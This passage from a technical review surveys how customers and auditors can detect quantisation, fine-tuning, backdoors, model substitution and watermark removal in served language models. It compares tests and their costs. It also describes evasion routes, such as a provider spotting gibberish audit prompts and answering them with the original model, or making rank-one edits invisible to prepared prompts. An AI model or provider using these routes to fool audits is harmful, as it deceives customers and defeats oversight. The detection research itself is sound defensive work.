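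Other features of the experiment probably explain much of the rest. LoRA trained only the attention matrices, while full fine-tuning could change every part of the model. LoRA also usually starts with one of each pair of thin matrices set to zero, so their product starts at zero and the first steps have little effect. Rounding may also have erased some of the smallest updates. The researchers trained in bfloat16, in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, a hundred times the learning rate.

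The low learning rate also limits how well these results apply to real LoRA fine-tunes. TinyChange uses 10⁻⁶ for both kinds of training, but people who train with LoRA often choose rates around 10⁻⁴. An ordinary LoRA fine-tune on thousands of examples would probably move the weights much further than they moved in the benchmark's copies, and so be easier to detect. The results are more relevant to an attacker who deliberately keeps the change small.

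### Border inputs on the same benchmark

The two text tests used prompts that nobody had chosen for their sensitivity. Border-input tracking instead begins by looking for prompts on which the model is undecided. Chauvin and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Make a list of very short prompts, ideally one token each.
2. Send each prompt three times at temperature zero. Keep it as a border input if the first tokens of the answers differ.
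3. Send each border input another 50 times to record how often each token appears.
4. To check the model later, send five border inputs three times each, and raise an alarm if the average total variation distance from the old answers is above a threshold.

If two tokens are exactly tied, three samples will include both of them 75% of the time. The search can skip any ties this misses because it needs only a few prompts.

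Border inputs were uncommon but easy enough to find. Among 20,000 prompts per model, the researchers found between 105 and 1,182, or roughly 0.5% to 6%. At those rates, finding five would take about 250 to 2,900 requests and cost no more than five cents at the prices above. OLMo 2 began every answer with the same token, so the researchers used its second token instead.

Border-input tracking reached a ROC AUC of about 0.9 on the extended benchmark, using five prompts and three new answers to each. Hourly checks with this setup cost $2.2 a year. The next-best text method at that cost, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61. Border-input tracking scored 0.87 even when the change was a single step of full fine-tuning. Log probability tracking was still slightly better overall.

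Comparing the methods at $2.2 a year puts model equality testing at a disadvantage because its prompts are long. That budget allows about $0.00025 per hourly check, enough for roughly one Wikipedia prompt with a five-token answer. It is fairer to compare what the methods cost at similar accuracy. Model equality testing needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, about 30 times as much as border-input tracking. Neither model equality testing nor the benchmark questions reached 0.9 at any setting the researchers tried.

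The $2.2 figure covers all 15 answers every hour, unlike the $0.14 quoted for log probability tracking. Calculated the same way, log probability tracking costs about $1.40, so the two methods are much closer in price than the published figures suggest.

Chauvin and colleagues chose five prompts and three answers after trying several combinations on the same benchmark, which may slightly overstate their method's performance. But they also tried different settings for the competing methods, and the gap between their method and the others is far too large for this to explain.

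### How much the average scores depend on the benchmark

A ROC AUC averaged over TinyChange depends on which sizes of change the researchers included. For example, a test might always detect pruning of at least 1/16 of the weights but only guess when fewer are pruned. On the original series, which stops at 1/1,024, it would score 1 on five copies and 0.5 on six, for an average of 0.73. If the series continued down to one weight in a million, the same test would average 0.62.

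Log probability tracking was only slightly ahead of border inputs when both ran on the same extended benchmark. That is better evidence than the figures from separate studies, 0.915 for log probabilities and 0.9 for border inputs, which do not show that the methods are almost equally good.

The averages also include the changes in each series that are easiest to detect. Removing every weight, or adding noise with a standard deviation of 1, destroys a model, so almost any test should detect it. Such copies raise the average scores of weak tests without showing whether those tests could detect a realistic change.

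An average is also a poor guide to how a test performs on any one change. A score of 0.9 could mean the test detects 80% of the copies perfectly and does no better than chance on the other 20%. For someone worried about a particular kind of tampering, the smallest change the test detects is more useful than the average.

### What text access still lacks

The results with border inputs are strong evidence that text answers can reveal small changes. With the same level of access as model equality testing, the method could often detect a single training step. The log probability study on its own would support the common belief that text answers are too coarse for this, but the earlier text tests were weak mostly because of their prompts and temperature.

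*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that the prompt and the model both affect whether text alone reveals a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights. With the right prompt, the switch was detectable in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while two runs of the 16-bit version rarely looked different from each other.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to choose from a list of letters, numbers or colours. They compare how often each option appears in answers from a suspect service and from a trusted one, then combine the evidence from all the questions. With five questions and 250 requests in total, the test detected most complete swaps among 16 models, for less than five cents per audit. But 50 answers to a single question can reliably reveal a change only if the share choosing a popular option moves by at least about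 20 percentage points. Replacing the model can easily cause a shift that large, but a single training step on ordinary questions probably can't. Miao and colleagues also found that changing the settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.

Log probabilities still have practical advantages, because almost any prompt works. The checker can start at once and keep using the same prompt after a change. Border inputs work only for the model on which the checker found them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that they may need replacing after every change, and proposes a fixed set of prompts for all models instead. Some models also have very few border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found none on about a quarter of them.

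For these reasons, there is still a case for wider grey-box access, even with better text tests. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin urges providers to return log probabilities, especially when there is little risk of someone using them to copy the model, as with open models.

Both methods examine only the start of an answer. A provider could shorten answers by raising the probability of the token that ends them, and this might not change the first token. Chauvin and colleagues consider such cases rare, since most changes to a model affect every token.

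A dishonest provider could also evade either method by recognising its prompts, since single letters and isolated tokens sent every hour are easy to notice. The rank-based uniformity test described earlier avoids this problem by using queries that resemble normal traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2026) reports that the test detected quantisation and harmful fine-tuning better than earlier methods with the same number of queries. Neither TinyChange comparison included the test, so it is unclear how it would perform on changes as small as one training step.

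## Language models: which kinds of change are hardest to detect

TinyChange measures how small a change each test can detect, but most real tampering is larger, such as fine-tuning on thousands of examples or quantising the whole model. Several groups have tried to detect changes of this size from text answers alone. Specially prepared prompts often revealed them, while tests on ordinary text usually missed 8-bit quantisation.

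### Preparing sensitive prompts

ESF and RESF both use the original weights to search for sensitive prompts. For RESF, Hu and colleagues replace Fisher information with a cheaper measure based on entropy, which is how undecided the model is about its first token:

H(x) = −Σ_y p₀(y | x) · log p₀(y | x)

The entropy is zero when the model always gives the same token. The sensitivity S(x) of a prompt is the length of the gradient of H(x) with respect to the weights, or how fast the entropy can change as the weights move. Hu and colleagues show that the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix add up to at least S(x)² / (log V)², where V is the vocabulary size, so a high S(x) guarantees some Fisher information. Their search looks for the prompt that maximises

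J(x) = S(x) − λ · H(x)

where λ sets the penalty for high entropy. The penalty favours prompts that the unchanged model answers predictably, which reduces false alarms.

RESF therefore uses different prompts from border-input tracking. When two tokens tie exactly, the entropy is at its maximum, so a small shift in either direction barely changes it and S(x) is close to zero. With only two candidate tokens, the entropy is most sensitive to a shift in their logits when the more likely token has a probability of about 82%. At a temperature of 1, such a prompt is only modestly less informative than a tie, with a Fisher term of about 0.15 compared with 0.25 for the tie.

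RESF chooses prompts for both sensitivity and low entropy, and both criteria improve detection. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, one RESF prompt detected a backdoor inserted by full fine-tuning 89% of the time, compared with 64% for prompts chosen only for sensitivity and 43% for prompts chosen only for low entropy.

In ESF, Bai and colleagues save time by searching for prompts that make the output of the second-to-last layer as large as possible. The last layer multiplies that output by its weights to produce the logits, so a given change to those weights shifts the logits more when the output is larger. They argue that a prompt sensitive to changes in one layer tends to be sensitive to changes in the others. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reduced the time to prepare a prompt from 509 seconds to 147.

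### RESF's two-stage test

ESF's check is simple. The owner records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt, and the checker raises an alarm if the suspect model gives any other token. RESF uses more answers and allows for a change in temperature:

1. The owner records the original model's first-token probabilities at a temperature of 0.7 and keeps every token above 1%.
2. The checker sends the prompt to the suspect model up to 100 times and notes the first token of each answer.
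3. If a token that isn't on the list appears too early, the checker raises an alarm. The cut-off is set so that an unchanged model triggers it about 1% of the time. For example, if unlisted tokens have a combined probability of 0.1%, one of them must appear within the first 11 answers.
4. From the 30th answer onwards, the checker also compares the token counts with those expected from the original model at the best-fitting temperature, and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

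Lowering the temperature raises every probability to the same power β and rescales the results to add up to one:

q_i(β) = p_i^β / Σ_j p_j^β

Suppose three tokens have recorded probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Halving the temperature sets β to 2 and changes them to about 96%, 3% and 0.4%. No temperature can make the third token more common than the second. If the suspect model gave the three tokens 80, 5 and 15 times in 100 answers, the chi-squared statistic, which measures the mismatch between observed and expected counts, would be about 27. The alarm threshold is about 15, so the checker would flag the model.

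A lower temperature can make changes harder to detect, because the model outputs its less likely tokens less often. At a temperature of 0.1, testing with five prompts still detected at least 84% of poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. A higher temperature can cause more false positives, because unlisted tokens are more likely to appear in an unchanged model's answers. With one prompt, the false positive rate on the same model rose from 1.5% at a temperature of 0.7 to 2.1% at 1.0.

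Hu and colleagues also give an incorrect formula for false positives. It puts the chance of getting a token other than the most likely one at no more than H / log V, where H is the entropy and V is the vocabulary size. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, H is 0.33. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula then gives a maximum of 2.8%, but the true chance is 10%. The measured false positive rates do not depend on this formula.

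### What RESF detected

Hu and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and inserted backdoors by poisoning 500 of the examples. The table gives the range of detection rates across the models.

| Change | One prompt | Five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75–88% | 99.99–100% |
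| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 50–73% | 99.99% |
| LoRA | 32–64% | 97.8–99.99% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning | 76–89% | 99.99–100% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 59–74% | 99.99% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 35–55% | 96.4–99.99% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 38–82% | 97.0–99.99% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 62–86% | 99.99–100% |
| Replacement with another model | 64–93% | 99.99–100% |
| No change (false positives) | 0.24–1.52% | 0.01–0.54% |

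Poisoning the training data barely changed the detection rates. Averaged over the five models, a single prompt detected 42% of LoRA copies, whether or not they had a backdoor. After full fine-tuning, it detected 81% of clean copies and 83% of poisoned ones. The test responds to how training changed the weights, so it doesn't show whether the changed model is dangerous.

The amount of training had surprisingly little effect on detection. One prompt detected the change 38% of the time after 10 steps on poisoned data, and detected the LoRA copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B 42% of the time by the end of training. In theory, the evidence should grow with the square of the distance the weights move. Perhaps some prompts react to almost any change and others to very few, so further training barely raises the detection rate.

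### How the results from five prompts fit together

Hu and colleagues do not state how they combine the results from five prompts, and their figures are inconsistent with the obvious rules. If one alarm were enough to flag a model, five prompts would produce more false positives than one, but on Qwen2.5-0.5B the false positive rate fell from 1.52% with one prompt to 0.54% with five. Requiring three alarms out of five would reduce false positives, but it would also reduce the detection rate for LoRA from 38% to about 28%, whereas the reported rate rose to 98.8%.

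No rule based only on five separate verdicts could produce both results. If a randomly chosen prompt misses the LoRA copy 62% of the time, five such prompts will all miss it at least about 9% of the time. To detect 98.8% of copies, the rule would have to flag many models that had passed all five prompts. Combining all the answers before deciding could improve both rates, and Hu and colleagues may have done this.

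ESF's published results have a similar problem. Bai and colleagues state that one alarm is enough to flag a model, and under that rule adding prompts cannot lower the false positive rate. But the reported rate fell from 11.2% with one prompt to 2.8% with five when the suspect model sampled from a wider range of tokens than the owner had recorded.

The one-prompt results are therefore better for comparing kinds of change. However, the two methods use different amounts of evidence, because RESF uses up to 100 answers per prompt while ESF appears to use only one.

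### Quantisation and ordinary text

Cai and colleagues examined whether a customer could detect 8-bit weights without preparing special prompts. They trained classifiers to distinguish the original model's text from a quantised copy's, using 10,000 examples from each. Across four models and four types of classifier, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Similar classifiers had earlier achieved about 98% on text from different models, and about 80% on text from larger and smaller models in the same series.

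The two versions may write differently even if a classifier's accuracy on single texts is near 50%. If its true accuracy were 51%, a checker could combine its results on about 5,400 answers and detect the quantised model 90% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%. Few customers would pay for that many answers to run one check.

Benchmark scores were little better as evidence. When Cai and colleagues quantised five models to an eight-bit floating-point format, each model's MMLU score changed by less than half a percentage point. A few scores on other benchmarks changed more, but in both directions. Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics benchmark, while the 70-billion-parameter version rose from 29.6% to 33.2% on hard science questions. A customer would struggle to distinguish these changes from ordinary variation or the effect of a different temperature. Asking the models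 directly did not help, because they correctly stated details such as their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time.

Model equality testing had a detection rate below 20% on the smaller models, often close to its 5% false positive rate. It did better on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median detection rate, but their median also covered watermarked models and coarser quantisation, which change the output more.

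### The rank-based uniformity test

A checker with a local copy of the approved model can get more information from each answer. For the rank-based uniformity test, Zhu et al. send the API 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and collect one answer to each. They then generate 100 answers per prompt with the local copy.

Each answer's score is the average log of its tokens' ranks in the local copy's predictions. A token ranked first contributes log 1, or 0, and a token ranked tenth contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The checker then calculates the share of local answers that scored lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If 70 of the 100 local answers scored lower, the result for that prompt is 0.70.

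An honest provider's results should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]²

where n is the number of prompts and r_i is the i-th smallest result. A large ω² means that the API's answers are consistently more or less typical than they should be, or bunch together in some other way.

Zhu et al. increased the altered model's share of the answers from zero to 100% and averaged the detection rate over all the shares. Random guessing scores 0.05 on this scale, because the false positive rate is 5%. The scores for quantised models were as follows.

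| Model | 4-bit: chat | 4-bit: code | 4-bit: maths | 8-bit: chat | 8-bit: code | 8-bit: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A score of 0.39 is better than it sounds, because a test would get it if it always detected the change when the altered model wrote at least 64% of the answers and guessed when it wrote fewer. But on Gemma and Mistral, the test detected 8-bit weights no better than guessing would. Hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers were much easier to detect, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

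Zhu et al.'s test also detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, or about 16 steps. It did so with both harmful and harmless training data, and it outperformed model equality testing throughout. Sixteen LoRA steps changed the model much less in TinyChange, because Zhu et al. used a learning rate 100 times as high and 32 examples per step. Their result supports the view that an ordinary LoRA fine-tune is much easier to detect than the LoRA copies in TinyChange.

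In pairwise tests of complete replacement among five models, the rank-based test again outperformed model equality testing.

### Why prepared prompts detect more

Most ordinary prompts provide little evidence of a small change. In Hu and colleagues' two-stage test, a single unoptimised prompt detected between 14% and 24% of backdoored copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. Optimised prompts detected between 42% and 89%. The number of answers was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompts.

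The unusual wording of the prompts probably also helps. Developers of quantisation methods try to preserve a model's behaviour on normal text, and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also leaves much of that behaviour intact. Neither process is designed to preserve the model's output on 20 tokens of gibberish, which is what the searches usually produce.

A provider can easily recognise gibberish prompts and answer them with the original model. Gibberish has high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary 20-token passages had a perplexity of about 20, while Hu and colleagues' prompts averaged about 5,700 and Bai and colleagues' prompts averaged more than five million.

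When Bai and colleagues required their prompts to stay close to natural text, perplexity fell to 66, but a single prompt detected only 27.6% of changes. Hiding the optimised tokens among 100 tokens of ordinary text lowered perplexity to 43, and they report that detection rates remained comparable. Hu and colleagues reached a perplexity of 32 the same way.

### Replacement by a different or related model

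Complete replacement is usually the easiest change to detect, but replacement with a closely related model is harder to detect than replacement with an unrelated one. With one ESF prompt, Bai and colleagues detected a swap between model families at least 99.8% of the time. For swaps between the two Qwen models, the rate was 67% in one direction and 74% in the other.

Even simple features of writing style can distinguish models if the checker collects enough text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked five OpenAI models for thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features such as length, sentiment and the share of long words, then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare whole distributions instead of averages. Word count, which can be calculated without a second language model, was among the best features.

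Dima and colleagues also added a line to Llama 3 70B's system prompt that called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" but told it to ignore the description. Across 3,000 book reviews, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Calling it the "brightest and happiest" also lowered sentiment, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, although individual reviews looked normal. These experiments compared different models and prompts, so they do not show whether style features could reveal a fine-tuned or quantised copy.

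*API-TAIL* (2026) tests larger and more recent models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, against a harder kind of replacement in which only one request in ten goes to a substitute. The checker runs each answer through a local copy of the approved model and calculates

z = (surprisal of the answer − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

where surprisal is the negative log probability of the text. The checker chooses the temperature at which the z scores add up to roughly zero, so that a provider's choice of settings has less effect. An alarm follows if too many individual answers still have a z above 3. To set the limit, the checker runs the approved model locally under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and uses the one that requires the highest limit.

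The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect each substitute for Qwen3.8-27B. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and used fixed sampling settings, while long answers had up to 400 and used the provider's default settings.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
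| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The previous release of the same size was the hardest substitute to detect, probably because it writes much like its successor. Its long answers from the developer's platform went almost undetected even when they made up a quarter of the total. Default settings that favour likely words could explain this, since they would make the substitute's text look more typical of the approved model.

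### Reinforcement learning and direct editing

Chauvin and colleagues list distillation (training one model to imitate another) and further reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) among the changes a deployed model may undergo. Neither TinyChange nor the ESF and RESF experiments cover them. The theory of small changes applies whatever the training method, so a reinforcement learning update should be detectable if it moves the weights far enough in a visible direction. The fine-tuning results do not show how far a typical reinforcement learning update moves the weights.

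Direct editing is harder to predict from these experiments. Bai and colleagues' theory assumes that tampering moves the weights in a random direction. The rank-one edit in the Stealthium attack instead adds the product of a column u and a row vᵀ to one weight matrix. If k is the input to that layer, the edit changes the layer's output by

u · (v · k)

A prompt for which v · k is zero gives the same answer after the edit as before, even if it is very sensitive to random changes. Someone altering a single fact has good reason to choose v so that v · k is small for unrelated prompts. A test that uses a prepared prompt could therefore miss the edit, though anyone able to compare the weights would find it immediately.

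### Ranking the changes

ESF and RESF provide the broadest comparison because their developers tested both on the same five models with mostly the same changes. The table gives the average detection rate with one prompt.

| Change | ESF | RESF |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | 55% | 60% |
| LoRA | 67% | 42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 74% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 70% | 65% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 71% | 68% |
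| 4-bit quantisation | 70% | 76% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93% | 81% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning | 93% | 83% |
| Replacement with another model | 96% | 84% |

In both studies, replacement and full fine-tuning are the easiest to detect, with 4-bit quantisation and last-layer tuning in the middle. LoRA and 8-bit quantisation are generally the hardest, though which of the two is harder varies between the studies. LoRA was the hardest to detect for RESF and for the text tests on TinyChange, while 8-bit quantisation was the hardest for ESF.

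The two searches find different prompts, which may explain the disagreement. The training settings may also have differed. Bai and colleagues report a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but Hu and colleagues do not give theirs. The number of answers does not explain the disagreement, since ESF detected LoRA more often with apparently far fewer answers. Results also vary between models. RESF detected 8-bit quantisation 82% of the time on Llama 3.2 1B and 38% on Llama 3 8B.

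Tests on ordinary text give stronger evidence that 8-bit quantisation is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues' classifiers completely failed to detect it, and the rank-based test scored close to chance on two of three models, even though it detected LoRA training at a normal learning rate within a few steps. For a customer without prepared prompts, 8-bit quantisation is probably the hardest common change to detect, except perhaps for an unusually light LoRA fine-tune.

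Researchers also disagree about how a test should treat changed settings. Zhu et al. consider it useful for a test to react to an unexpected temperature, whereas *API-TAIL* treats a range of temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts as legitimate. When thresholds were set high enough to allow for all of these, neither the rank-based test nor model equality testing detected any of the cases in which a substitute model answered one request in ten. *API-TAIL* also treats endpoints with 8-bit floating-point weights as legitimate, so its test is meant to ignore the change that is hardest to detect with ordinary text tests.

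## Detecting that a watermark has been removed

A tamper test detects a difference in the model, but an owner who suspects that somebody has removed a watermark has to rely on the watermark's absence. Suppose a developer releases an open model with a robust watermark, and a company later sells a model that behaves much like it. If the developer can't find the watermark in the company's model, the company may have removed it, ordinary fine-tuning may have erased it, or the company may have trained its own model, which never had the watermark.

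### The two findings

To prove that a watermark was removed, a developer must show that the suspect model derives from the marked one and that the watermark is gone. Checking for the watermark will not catch a mistake about derivation, because every unrelated model lacks it too. Any unrelated model that a lineage test wrongly flags will therefore look like a copy with the watermark removed.

Showing that a watermark was removed also requires showing that the suspect model came from the marked version itself. Owners often add a watermark to a finished model, so an unmarked parent exists. Someone who started from that parent would have a close relative of the marked model without having removed anything. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models fine-tuned separately from a common ancestor as related, so a positive result from its tests would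 not show whether the suspect model came from the marked version or from the unmarked parent. The simplest safeguard is never to release the unmarked parent.

An owner who can read the suspect's weights might also look for the change that marking made. Let m be that change, and let d be the difference between the suspect's weights and the unmarked parent's. The ratio

(d · m) / (m · m)

should be near 1 if the suspect started from the marked version and its later training had nothing to do with the mark. It should be near 0 if the suspect started from the parent. A successful removal could also bring it near 0, so only a high value would settle the matter. This is a suggestion and not an established test.

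Even together, the two findings don't show that anyone removed the mark on purpose, because ordinary changes can also erase it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often they do. Suppose one in ten companies that reuse the model deliberately strips the mark, and always succeeds. A missing mark then raises the probability of deliberate removal from 10% to only 11% if ordinary fine-tuning erases the mark 89% of the time, but to 92% if fine-tuning erases it 1% of the time.

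### Checking that the mark is gone

Designers of watermark detectors normally keep the false positive rate low so that owners do not claim somebody else's model. For a claim of removal, the miss rate matters more, because a watermark that the detector misses looks the same as one that has been removed. The checks an owner can run depend on the type of watermark and the owner's access to the model.

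| Kind of mark | With the weights | With log probabilities | With answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Read the mark with a secret key | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Shown by secret trigger inputs | Run the triggers and measure the probability of the secret reply | Measure the same probability, if the API reports it | See whether the secret reply appears |
| In generated text | Generate and test any amount of text, if training put the mark in the weights | Look for raised probabilities of favoured tokens | Count favoured tokens over many answers |

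Suppose an examiner uses a key to read 256 bits from a suspect model's weights. An unmarked model would match about 128 of them by chance, give or take 8. If 130 match, the mark is gone or was never there. If 180 match, which would happen by chance less than once in ten billion tries, the model once carried the mark and something has damaged it. A damaged mark is better evidence than a missing one because it also shows which model the suspect came from. The "usually nothing" entries have exceptions, since some methods add random noise to the weights and later detect that noise in the model's text.

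When a watermark relies on trigger inputs, log probabilities can reveal a weakened mark that doesn't show up in sampled answers. If fine-tuning has cut the probability of the secret reply from 99% to 2%, there is about an 82% chance that none of ten sampled answers will contain it. But 2% is still far higher than the probability an unmarked model would give to a random string.

A common text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each word, then makes the green ones more likely. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and a share g of n generated tokens turns out green, the detector computes

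z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

With γ at 25%, a marked model might produce 40% green tokens. About 360 tokens are then enough to keep both the false positive rate and the miss rate at 0.1%. If later training reduces the green share to 26%, the same error rates require about 73,000 tokens. An owner can therefore show only that any remaining signal is weaker than some limit, never that the mark has gone completely.

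When the sampling software adds this watermark, reading the weights cannot show whether a service once used it.

### How well marks survive ordinary changes

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) compared three marks on three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Two were older trigger marks. One taught the model to answer eight odd prompts with the same random string, and the other taught it up to 1,024 specific wrong answers to ordinary questions. The third, their own design, taught the model to favour green tokens only when writing in French.

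To add the French mark, they trained each model to imitate a watermarked version of itself on French text and penalised it for raising any token's probability on other text. Average benchmark scores changed by no more than one percentage point. To detect the mark, they sent 1,000 French prompts, joined the answers, each up to 200 tokens long, and calculated one z-score for the combined text.

The table shows their detection results averaged over the three models. Where they tried several settings for a kind of change, the results are also averaged over those settings. They ran each check five times.

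| Change | Eight prompts | Up to 1,024 prompts | French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different temperature | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New system prompt | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 73% | 17% | 100% |
| Pruning 50% of weights | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 22% | 11% | 100% |

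A missing trigger mark is weak evidence of deliberate removal, because ordinary fine-tuning usually erases it. LoRA erased it at least as often as full fine-tuning did, although small LoRA changes are among the hardest for a tamper test to detect. The results with new system prompts suggest that the mark may also still be in the weights but no longer show in the answers. Reading the weights would settle whether it is still there, but sending more of the same prompts might not.

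The French mark survived further training, even on French conversations. That training weakened the signal in each answer, but the mark was still detectable in 1,000 answers taken together. Earlier research cited by Gloaguen and colleagues found that text watermarks in open weights don't last through ordinary fine-tuning. The two results may be compatible, because a watermark can be too faint to detect in a single passage but still detectable across 200,000 tokens. If the French mark proves as durable elsewhere, its absence from a derived model would be much more suspicious than the absence of a trigger mark.

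A fingerprint that survives ordinary changes to a model may not survive an attack. Research cited in *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) indicates that many fingerprints fail against someone determined to remove them.

### Lineage tests that use the weights

Shao and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of lineage tests for language models. They collected 149 versions of seven open models, including fine-tuned, quantised and merged ones, and tested eight methods on 1,937 pairs. The table covers six of these methods. Its first two columns of figures give overall results, and the rest give the ROC AUC for particular changes.

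| Method | Access | ROC AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | Fine-tuning | LoRA and similar | Quantisation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | White-box | 0.995 | 99% | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | White-box | 0.994 | 94% | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| REEF | White-box | 0.896 | 63% | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| TRAP | Black-box | 0.712 | 23% | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
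| Model equality testing | Black-box | 0.654 | 36% | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.568 |
| LLMmap | Black-box | 0.632 | 25% | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.579 |

The two best methods compare weights directly. PDF measures the spread of the values in each attention matrix, which gives only 128 numbers for a model with 32 layers and four such matrices per layer. HuRef multiplies certain weight matrices together, choosing combinations whose products stay the same when someone rearranges the model without changing its function. Shao and colleagues suggest that weights work best because they differ greatly between independently trained models, whereas activations partly reflect the shared test inputs.

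Zhu and colleagues' independence tests go further by giving a p-value. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. If two training runs start from different random numbers, unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning usually preserves the order. The first test therefore works as follows:

1. Pair each hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
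2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation.
3. Convert the correlation to a p-value for that layer, then combine the layers with Fisher's method.

If d_i is the difference between the positions of the two units in pair i, and h is the number of units, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (h(h² − 1))

For unrelated models, r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√h, or roughly 0.01 for a layer of 11,000 units. If heavy fine-tuning left only a tenth of the units recognisable, r for that single layer would still be about 0.1, or ten standard deviations above zero.

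Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The p-values for related pairs were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent, even for a model trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and ran four tests at each of four stages of training. The lowest p-value was 0.027, which could easily occur by chance among 16 results.

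The first test requires a shared architecture and ordinary training. A second test requires neither. It matches the units of the two models twice, using two sets of activations that depend on the same units, and checks whether the matchings agree. Its output is not guaranteed to be a valid p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The test also works on pruned models, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models. A related analysis of individual weight matrices found parts of Mistral 7B inside StripedHyena, a hybrid model that combines some of Mistral's layers with others. According to its published abstract, *AWM*, a later method, also matches weight matrices and targets models that have been pruned or trained much further.

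These tests do not cover distillation. Zhu and colleagues treat a model trained from a fresh random start on another model's answers as independent, because it inherits no weights.

REEF compares activations instead. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, run the same 200 or so questions through both models and record the activations of one layer in each. For each model, they build a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of questions. The score, called centred kernel alignment, measures how closely the two tables agree after centring:

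CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

where X and Y are the two sets of activations and HSIC measures the overlap between their tables. Both tables have one row per question, so the models can have layers of different widths.

With Llama 2 7B as the original, the average score was 0.96 for derived models, including a 4-bit version, and 0.24 for unrelated ones. The score stayed above 0.99 after fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens and above 0.92 after pruning. Models whose weights had gone into a merged model scored 0.94 to 0.96, but two that had contributed only their output probabilities to another merged model scored 0.62 and 0.67. Three further merging scores match three of the pruning scores to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

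REEF separates derived models from unrelated ones less cleanly on the larger benchmark than in a few well-chosen examples. Its ROC AUC for Llama 2 7B was 0.750, its lowest for any original model, so an unrelated model outscored a derived one in about a quarter of comparisons.

The two studies disagree about HuRef in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues found that its similarity score fell to 0.23 after the heaviest fine-tuning and called this a failure. But a score of 0.23 is compatible with a high ROC AUC if unrelated models score lower.

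### Lineage tests that use probabilities or answers

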